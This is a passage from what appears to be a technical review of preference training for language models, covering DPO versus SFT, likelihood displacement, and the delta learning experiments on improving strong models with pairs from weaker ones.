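| Good explanation, rare | 49% | 5% | 10% | 7% |

The reverse step takes more probability away from the false explanation and gives most of it to the good explanation that the model already favours. The forward step doubles the rare explanation's probability but leaves the false one as the most common answer. Both would eventually reach the ideal policy, but developers usually stop training before then to avoid overfitting.

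The reverse step is not always faster. Its size depends on $p$, so the step barely changes the probability of a response that the model almost never gives. If the starting probabilities were 98%, 1% and 1%, a forward step would cut the false explanation to 92% and a reverse step only to 97.5%. Copying then works better, provided someone can supply good responses to copy. A dataset sampled from the model itself would contain very few.

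Tajwar and colleagues show that DPO on fixed data is also mode-seeking, although it doesn't minimise the reverse divergence. When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response, a disproportionate share of that probability goes to responses that are already likely. DPO also separates good responses from bad ones more directly than SFT does. SFT can lower the probability of a bad response only as a side effect of raising that of a good one, and in their experiments, SFT on chosen responses alone made the rejected ones more likely too.

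### When copying the best response is enough

Copying works well when the reference policy already produces high-reward responses fairly often. This was true in Mode Length, where SFT did about as well as DPO. In the bandit problem, the gap between copying and IPO was smaller when the reward peaked near the tokens the reference policy was most likely to produce. When Tajwar and colleagues shortened the responses in that problem to a single token, best-of-N beat IPO.

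Claim A is therefore a reasonable approximation if the model needs only a small adjustment. A model that already explains the sky in plain words half the time can learn to do so consistently from good examples. One that nearly always uses jargon benefits more from training that also makes jargon less likely. Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference data to usually require the larger change, because raters tend to prefer responses much longer than those a reference policy typically writes.

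### How DPO can lower both likelihoods

The negative gradient also creates the risk of likelihood displacement. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show why the rejected response tends to dominate the DPO loss. If the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%, halving the rejected response's probability lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen one's, but requires a change of five percentage points instead of 40. The chosen response can become at most 2.5 times as likely, whereas the rejected one's probability can fall by a factor of a thousand or a million.

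Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, use the term *likelihood underdetermination* for the fact that the loss determines only the gap in likelihood between the two responses. They add that once the gap is wide enough, the loss does almost nothing to raise the chosen response's likelihood again.

Likelihood displacement does not happen in every run. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, DPO lowered the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected responses. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, it raised the likelihood of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to model size and to the data, since the UltraFeedback responses came from different models and were easier to tell apart. In the bandit problem, displacement appeared as they added prompts without enlarging the model.

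### Where the probability goes

The lost probability has to go to other responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that much of it goes to whatever was already most likely under the model, which they call the *squeezing effect*. The effect follows from the softmax, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. Pushing down one token lowers its score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability.

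The table shows a single downward push of size one on a model choosing among four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.3% | 74.9% |
| B | 10% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| C | 9% | 4.9% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains more than nine, mostly from B and C. If B were part of a good response, that response would lose almost half its probability at this token position. Pushing down the likely token A instead raises the probability of all the other tokens.

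This helps to explain why on-policy data works well with a negative gradient. The model might well give a rejected response that was sampled from it, so pushing that response down spreads probability to alternatives, but a rejected response from another model may already be very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the squeezing effect strengthens during DPO, because training keeps making the rejected responses less likely.

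Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. But the total log-likelihood of the model's top choice of token at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. This was a bigger rise than SFT produced for the chosen responses themselves (from −130 to −90). A string of individually likely tokens isn't necessarily a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

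### When the model learns the opposite

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to responses that are just as good. It can be necessary for improvement, since a policy that learns to write something better than the chosen response will produce the chosen response less often. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement *benign* in these cases and *catastrophic* when the probability moves to much worse responses.

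They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely. Because there was only one prompt and the answers were single words, conflicting examples and long responses can't have caused these drops.

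The cause is that a model scores each word by comparing the word's vector (a list of numbers) with its internal state, and related words have similar vectors. Suppose that each vector is a single number measuring agreement, with "Yes" at +2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, −2 − (−3) = +1, which is towards agreement. A move of 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 2 and lowers "No" by 2 and "Never" by 3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the model also becomes more likely to say "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the part that two similar words' vectors share still cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

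For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses fell in likelihood, and in the groups with low scores the chosen responses rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

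The most serious result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two responses to each prompt from each model, labelled the better one as chosen, and trained with DPO. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training often made one refusal less likely to favour another. Because the two were similar, this made refusals in general less likely, and the models began to comply.

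This result weakens the case for training on every sub-optimal response. On-policy sampling avoids very unlikely rejected responses, but it can produce pairs in which the two responses are too similar. The risk was clear here because refusing and complying are opposites. DPO usually improves general instruction-following, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

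### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is to leave out pairs that are too similar. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses prevented the fall too, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models avoided the problem without filtering.

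Ren and Sutherland took the opposite approach and made the rejected responses more likely before pushing them down. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ordinary DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one trained only on the chosen responses. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After two more epochs, its win rates were 67% and 54%. Copying the rejected responses first therefore made pushing them down later more useful, which is further evidence against Claim A. The method makes sense only if the rejected responses are reasonably good, as Ren and Sutherland say they are in the datasets they used.

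Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, studied pairs with a small quality gap. They suspect these pairs cause displacement because the two responses are often alike. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on three groups of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and performance fell as the gap shrank. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on pairs with a gap of at least half a point, then SFT on the chosen responses from the other 7,387 pairs. It beat DPO and several variants on three benchmarks with AI judges. MixDPO uses only the better response from the close pairs, so its success supports a narrow version of Claim A.

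### Changing the loss

NCA sets a fixed target for each response, which is one way to keep chosen responses from losing probability. Another is to add an SFT term to DPO, but Cho and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the term's weight. A weight of 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, and a weight of 10 pulled the policy far from the reference. Even at a common setting, the SFT term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so training becomes mostly imitation. DPO-Positive (DPOP) instead adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. Cho and colleagues show that training can still minimize this loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whether or not the chosen response becomes more likely.

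Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much training can gain from the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces that response's probability with the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l|x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x).$$

The mixture can never fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$, so beyond a certain point the only way to lower the loss is to raise the probability of the chosen response. For a dataset with one pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its original probability, as long as the loss falls at every step. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a response that starts at 40% cannot drop below 20%. They report that Bounded-DPO outperformed DPO and the other two remedies. However, the policy that minimises its loss on a single pair gives the chosen response every time, so a model that reached this minimum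 would not be able to surpass that response.

Guo and colleagues avoid that outcome by including the unlabelled responses. They show that the DPO loss has two parts, one that rewards preferred responses and one that keeps the policy near the reference. In theory, the second part covers every possible response, but standard DPO computes it only for the labelled pair. They cover the rest by treating all unlabelled responses as a single extra response, whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled ones. At the optimum, the probability of every unlabelled response is multiplied by the same factor, that of preferred responses by a larger factor, and that of rejected ones by a smaller factor. Since probabilities must add up to one, the chosen response in a single pair cannot end up less likely than it began. In their experiments, the method, which they call PRO (unrelated to Song and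 colleagues' ranking method of the same name), did as well as DPO or better.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) targets the squeezing effect directly by weakening the downward push depending on how likely the rejected response currently is. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the total probability of each pair roughly constant, so that any probability the rejected response loses goes to the chosen one. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

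## Improving a strong model with pairs from weaker ones: the delta learning experiments

Most remedies for likelihood displacement are meant to keep the chosen response likely, which assumes that it is worth imitating. It may not be for a newer model, which may already write better answers than any in an older dataset. If the best response in a dataset limits the result, such a dataset cannot improve the model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models on pairs in which even the chosen response came from a model that was weaker than the one being trained or about equally good. Training on the chosen responses alone, so that the model learned to imitate them, usually made it worse, while DPO on the same pairs usually made it better.

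### The hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the *utility* of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, meaning whatever quality the developer wants to increase. The delta learning hypothesis is that some natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$ for the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, meet two conditions. The first, *low absolute utility*, is that the chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it hurts the model or at best does not help. The second, *extrapolated gain*, is that preference training on the pair still improves the model beyond the level of the chosen response.

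Suppose a policy's explanations of why the sky is blue already average 8 out of 10. SFT on the response scored 6, which gets the physics right but digresses, would pull the policy towards 6. DPO would instead train the policy to prefer that response to the one scored 3, which makes a false claim about the sea. If the policy still sometimes gets the physics wrong, learning from this contrast could make it more accurate and raise its average above 8, even though neither response is that good.

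A model that starts out better than the chosen responses will still be better than them if training does nothing, so ending up above them proves little in these experiments. The evidence against Claim B is the model's improvement, and its strength depends on how firmly each experiment establishes that the chosen responses were no better than the model's own. The hypothesis is only that some weak pairs are useful, not that most are.

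### Older models and a smaller sibling

Geng and colleagues first removed the responses of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B from UltraFeedback. These were the only models in the dataset rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The highest-rated of the 14 remaining models was Vicuna-33B, at 1,091. The researchers called the filtered dataset UltraFeedback-Weak and used it to train Llama 3.2 3B, rated 1,103, and Llama 3.1 8B, rated 1,176.

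These ratings leave room to doubt that the responses have low absolute utility. A lead of 85 points corresponds to winning about 62% of votes, and a lead of 12 points to about 52%, so Vicuna-33B would often beat either Llama model on a single prompt. GPT-4's scores were also used to select the chosen response from those remaining for each prompt, which makes the chosen responses better than what the models that wrote them usually produce.

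A second experiment removed this doubt. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts by taking the most likely token at every step, and used its answers as the chosen responses. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B generated the rejected responses in the same way. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs, so every chosen response was one the model already gave. The table shows averages over eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following.

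| Model | Pairs | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO with labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback-Weak | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback-Weak | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own answers over its sibling's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

SFT and DPO moved the average in opposite directions every time. The contrast was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The model started at 78.2, and SFT on the weak chosen responses cut its score to 59.9, while DPO raised it from the same starting point to 81.1.

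The sibling experiment is the strictest test of the ceiling claim here, but it produced the smallest gain, 0.4 points on average. Seven of the eight scores rose, with the largest increase on IFEval (1.8 points), while a reasoning test fell by 1.3 points. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings using only one of the eight tests, so they did not tune the model to the other seven. Still, the average gain could be due to chance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues retrained their own 8B models with different random seeds in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), and a four-test average had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points. In the sibling experiment, reversing the labels on the same prompts and responses lowered the average by 0.7 points, which is some evidence that the gain was not chance.

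### From six bold headings to eighty-one

Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, so that they could control it exactly. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for responses with exactly two, three or nine headings, checked the counts automatically, and trained the same model on about 16,000 examples. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for bolded sections.

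| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

No response in the 3-over-2 pairs had more than three headings, yet DPO on them raised the model's heading count from 5.9 to 81.1. Training on pairs with equal counts changed almost nothing, and training on reversed pairs nearly eliminated headings, so the increase came from the difference between the two responses. This clearly contradicts the ceiling claim for heading count, the quantity Geng and colleagues measured. SFT on responses with nine headings also overshot, producing 24.6, so some of the effect may be specific to headings, which are easy to add.

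Eighty-one headings is also far more than any reader would want. In one sample, the trained model answered a question about graph theory by putting nearly every word in bold, which gave it 89 "headings", up from five before training. Three headings were preferred to two in the training pairs, but nothing in the pairs indicated when more headings stop helping. Pairs in which six headings were preferred to twenty would have supplied that information. The result resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. A model can therefore surpass its data on one measure without surpassing it in overall quality, which takes a broader test to show.

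### Tülu 3 without the strong models

For that broader test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, a family of open models from the non-profit institute Ai2. Ai2 built Tülu 3's preference data by extending the UltraFeedback method. It sampled responses to each prompt from several randomly chosen models and added some from the Tülu 3 model that had just finished SFT. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four qualities. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one.

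In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) count 22 models in the pool, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The dataset covers about 271,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings cost roughly $10,000.

Geng and colleagues kept the original prompts and starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but generated new responses with only two small models and no judge. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, because they assumed the larger model's answer was better. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. When GPT-4o scored the chosen responses afterwards, they averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data. Geng and colleagues also built two datasets from other small models. The averages below cover 11 tests.

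| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Pool of 22 models | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak dataset matched training on the original one. Its 0.4-point lead is too small to count as a win, particularly since Geng and colleagues, following Ai2's practice, reported the best of five random seeds for this setting. The comparison is with the Tülu 3 model after DPO but before a later stage of reinforcement learning.

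The headline result is a weaker test of the ceiling claim than it looks, though, because Qwen 2.5 3B had a slightly higher average score than Tülu had before training, and did better on seven of the 11 tests. The table shows results for some of the tests.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 3B | Tülu before | Tülu after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
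| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |

Tülu's gain on MATH does not contradict the ceiling claim, because Tülu learned from a much better model and did not catch up with it. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model scored about twice as high as the model that wrote its chosen responses, which is evidence against the claim. The IFEval result is even better evidence, since Qwen was worse than Tülu at following precise instructions and training on Qwen's responses still improved Tülu by 7.3 points.

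The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models provide a cleaner test across all eleven benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 11.4 points less than Tülu and beat it only on MATH. Training on these pairs still raised Tülu's average on the other ten benchmarks by about 1.4 points, although it became slightly worse at both coding benchmarks.

SFT and DPO on the same responses moved Tülu's GSM8K score in opposite directions. Tülu scored 76.0% before training, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7%, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 44.4%. Geng and Lambert report that SFT lowered Tülu's score to 70.3% when it used the 3B model's responses and to 46.4% when it used the 1B model's, close to the 1B model's own score. DPO on pairs of the two models' responses raised Tülu's score to 81.5%.

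These scores measure the weaker models' average quality, so a dataset of more than 260,000 pairs will still contain many chosen responses better than what Tülu would have written for the same prompt. The full-scale results therefore show that a trained model can surpass the model that wrote its data, a slightly weaker conclusion than that it can surpass the best individual responses in that data. Only the headings and sibling experiments ruled out better responses by design.

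### What the pairs taught

Geng and colleagues read some of the Qwen pairs and found several kinds of difference between the responses. In one pair, a girl brings 30 cupcakes to a class with 24 pupils present, a teacher and an aide. The 3B model correctly answered that four would be left, while the 1.5B model left out the two adults and answered six. On factual questions the 3B model often gave more detail, and on questions with short answers it sometimes explained its reasoning where the 1.5B model gave only the answer. The chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so the pairs were not teaching the model to write longer responses.

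Labelling pairs by model size worked about as well as using GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. The method also worked with a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0. Training that model on its original preference data gave 54.8. Replacing DPO with SimPO, a reference-free method, gave Tülu an average of 62.4.

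However, Tülu seems to have picked up one of the larger model's weaknesses. Qwen 2.5 3B is worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), with an average score of 57.6, compared with 71.1 for the 1.5B model. Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the shared prompts probably caused part of the drop. But Tülu's score was almost unchanged, at 89.2, after training on pairs of Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B, in which the chosen model was the more resistant one.

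A model trained on preference pairs learns whatever differences exist between the two responses, including unintended ones. If the same two models generate every pair, the same differences recur thousands of times across the dataset. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines the resulting biases, which became a practical concern once Ai2 used such pairs to train its later Olmo 3 models.

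### Twenty-one pairs of Qwen models

Geng and colleagues next asked how large the quality gap needs to be. Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairings. They built a dataset from each pairing, using 100,000 Tülu 3 prompts and always labeling the larger model's response as the preferred one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on the 1-to-5 scale, and each dataset's gap was the difference between its two models' average scores.

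Performance after DPO rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 dataset followed the same trend, although Ai2 built it quite differently. Its gap and that of the 3B-over-1.5B data are both above 0.55, which may explain why the two datasets worked equally well.

The dataset with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B did worse than expected from its gap. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because it was the only dataset whose chosen responses came from a model substantially weaker than Tülu. A large gap apparently cannot make up for very poor chosen responses.

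For each size of chosen model, they then compared DPO on the best-performing pairing with SFT on the same model's responses. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and helped more as that model got stronger. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a bigger improvement than SFT on 72B responses, and using chosen responses from larger models added little. Comparing DPO results across sizes favoured the larger models, because the 72B result was the best of six pairings and the 3B result was the best of only two. SFT may have helped less because Tülu had already been through SFT on responses from people and GPT-4o.

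If the quality of the chosen responses had set the limit, the 72B responses should have improved Tülu much more than the 3B ones did. The levelling-off suggests that something else limited the improvement, such as Tülu's own abilities or the training method. It does not show that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than the quality of the chosen response, because the two often increase together. For example, pairing the 1.5B model's responses with chosen responses from a larger model increases both. Pan and colleagues dispute the emphasis on the gap and find that the quality of the chosen response matters more.

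Two datasets, one pairing the 72B model's responses with the 32B model's and the other pairing them with the 14B model's, made Tülu worse than it was before training. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was especially harmful because both responses were much better than Tülu's own, so making even the rejected one less likely suppressed good behaviour. Similarly, in the sky example, a policy that averages 5 and is trained to prefer the 9 over a response worth 8.5 would learn to avoid an answer far better than its own.

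### Why the difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved that this kind of learning works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression, where a *student* model sorts examples into two classes. Each example $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown direction in $d$-dimensional space and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product.

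Every model is also a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and $\theta^*$. A model 36 degrees from $\theta^*$ gets 36/180 of the labels wrong, so it is 80% accurate. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles to $\theta^*$ for the student, the better teacher $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher $\theta_r$. A higher cosine means higher accuracy.

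For each example, the better teacher supplies the chosen label $y_c$ and the worse teacher supplies the rejected label $y_r$. Nobody checks either against the truth, so some pairs are the wrong way round. The loss rewards the student for making the chosen label more likely and the rejected one less likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\log p_\theta(y_c|x) - \log p_\theta(y_r|x)\big).$$

One training step on one example moves the student in the direction $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. If the teachers agree, this is zero and the student learns nothing. Over many examples, the steps average out to a multiple of

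$$v_\Delta = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

which is the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. The part of $v_\Delta$ that lies along the truth has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however poor both of them are. If $\alpha_c = -0.1$ and $\alpha_r = -0.5$, the teachers are about 47% and 33% accurate, and both point away from the truth. Their difference still has a component of +0.4 towards it.

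The rest of $v_\Delta$ is error, and it can cancel the benefit if it reinforces mistakes that the student already makes. Condition C1 rules this out:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle \;>\; 0.$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's unit-length direction that is perpendicular to the truth, and $e_\Delta$ is the part of $v_\Delta$ that is perpendicular to the truth. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfect accuracy. The second term measures how much the teachers' errors line up with the student's.

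In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the second term is usually tiny. Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80% accurate student with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. The useful signal in this example is about 0.096, while the error term is typically around 0.013 in size.

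### What the condition leaves out

C1 guarantees an improvement, but the improvement can be small. If the errors of the student and both teachers are all unrelated, the formulas imply that the 80% student can reach only about 80.2%. Training also has to stop at the right moment, because the steps keep pointing in the same direction however much the student has learned. With endless training, the student's direction would approach $v_\Delta$, which is only about 57% accurate here. The model with 81 headings similarly kept moving in a direction that helped only at first.

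The possible gain is much larger if the two teachers make similar mistakes, because these largely cancel in the subtraction. If both teachers err in exactly the same direction, and the student's errors are unrelated to theirs, the student in this example could reach about 87%. This may be one reason pairs from a single model family work well, since two sizes of Qwen probably share many mistakes. Geng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

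The useful-signal term depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is. The theory therefore does not explain why 1.5B chosen responses did worse than their gap predicted, or why gaps above 0.55 brought no further benefit. Likelihood displacement also cannot occur in the theory, because with only two possible labels, any probability that the rejected one loses must go to the other. A language model can move that probability to countless other responses, including bad ones, so C1 does not cover the failures with the 72B model. Since the condition includes the unknown truth $\theta^*$, a developer cannot check it before training.

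### Tests with other models

Sun and colleagues later ran an experiment with a clearer difference in strength between the student and its teachers. They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on pairs of answers to 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, again using the larger model's answer as the preferred one. Each model that supplied answers scored below Qwen3-8B on all four tests.

| Pair | Average of the chosen model | Average of the rejected model | Qwen3-8B after DPO (72.5 before) |
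|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B over 1.5B | 67.2 | 55.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 62.7 | 53.4 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 58.7 | 47.3 | 73.3 |

With the DeepSeek pair, Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Its MATH score rose from 81.5 to 87.2, although the better teacher scored only 72.5. This is stronger evidence than the Tülu result that a model can surpass the source of its chosen responses. However, the two DeepSeek models had themselves learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so their responses may pass on some of R1's methods even where their own answers are wrong.

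The gains increased with the quality of the model that wrote the chosen responses, not with the size of the gap. The Llama pair had a wider gap than the Qwen pair (11.4 points against 9.3) but helped less. Three pairs from different model families are too few to confirm this pattern.

The labels were also very noisy. Only about a fifth of the pairs had one correct and one incorrect final answer. In the mathematics data, the larger model gave the correct answer in about two-thirds of those pairs.

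Training on all three sets of weak pairs together gave 74.9, less than training on the DeepSeek pair alone. Sun and colleagues got 79.3 by training a separate set of added parameters on each source and then merging the three.

Pairs from weaker models did not always help. On an information-search task, pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one benchmark by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two versions had trained in environments of different difficulty and so differed in ways unrelated to quality. If so, their errors would not cancel as they do in the proof.

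Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the experiments to a model that reasons at length before answering. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems, using responses from s1-7B as chosen and from s1-3B as rejected, without checking any answers. DPO on these pairs helped about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. One epoch of SFT on the s1-7B responses made Nemotron-8B worse, while one epoch on DeepSeek-R1's made it better.

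They then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and replaced s1-7B with progressively stronger models. Results in mathematics hardly changed, but results in science and coding, which the training data did not cover, improved steadily. A stronger chosen model can therefore help on tasks outside the training data even when it makes little difference on the tasks the data covers.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They used solutions from a single model, Nemotron-4B, to build pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% in mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterward, depending on the combination. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse improved the score slightly, whereas reversing the labels in the sibling experiment had made the model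 worse.

Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That may be true, but it does not obviously explain the reversed pairs, because a solution with a wrong answer will usually contain worse reasoning too. Some of the gain may have come from DPO on mathematical text in general, regardless of which response was labeled "chosen". Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the gain came from this.

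## Does the chosen response set the ceiling? Two tests that vary each half of the pair

The delta learning experiments suggest that a model can improve on the source of its chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for the opposite view. It argues that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result of DPO, and that the quality of the rejected response matters much less. It supports this with three mathematical results and with experiments that change one response in each pair while keeping the other fixed. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one of the paper's formulas also explains why weak pairs can work.

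### Responses missing from the data

The first result concerns a very good response $y_h$ that never appears in the dataset. Pan and colleagues prove that a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged:

$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h|x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h|x).$$

If the data contains only the sky responses scored 9, 7, 6 and 3, a fifth response that would score 10 cannot become more likely. A response in the data becomes more likely if it beats its alternatives more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it beats them less often than predicted.

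The proof treats the policy as a lookup table with a separate entry for every response, so training on one entry cannot affect another. A real language model produces every response with the same parameters, so training it to prefer one plain explanation to one full of jargon also changes the likelihood of plain explanations it has never seen. Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings is an extreme example.

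The theorem is not quite exact even for a lookup table. Suppose a step multiplies the probability of a chosen response by 1.1, from 40% to 44%, and divides that of a rejected one by 1.1, from 10% to 9.1%. The two now add up to 53.1% instead of 50%, so every probability has to shrink slightly to bring the total back to 100%.

DPO still gets no direct evidence about a response that is absent from the data, so any improvement there depends on generalisation from responses that are present. This is a weaker point than the ceiling claim. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), preference training on fixed data usually changes behaviour that is already within the model's reach, and seldom makes new behaviour reachable. This limit is closer to Claim C than to the ceiling claim.

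### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

For the second result, let $\pi_w(y|x)$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l(y|x)$ the distribution of rejected ones. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

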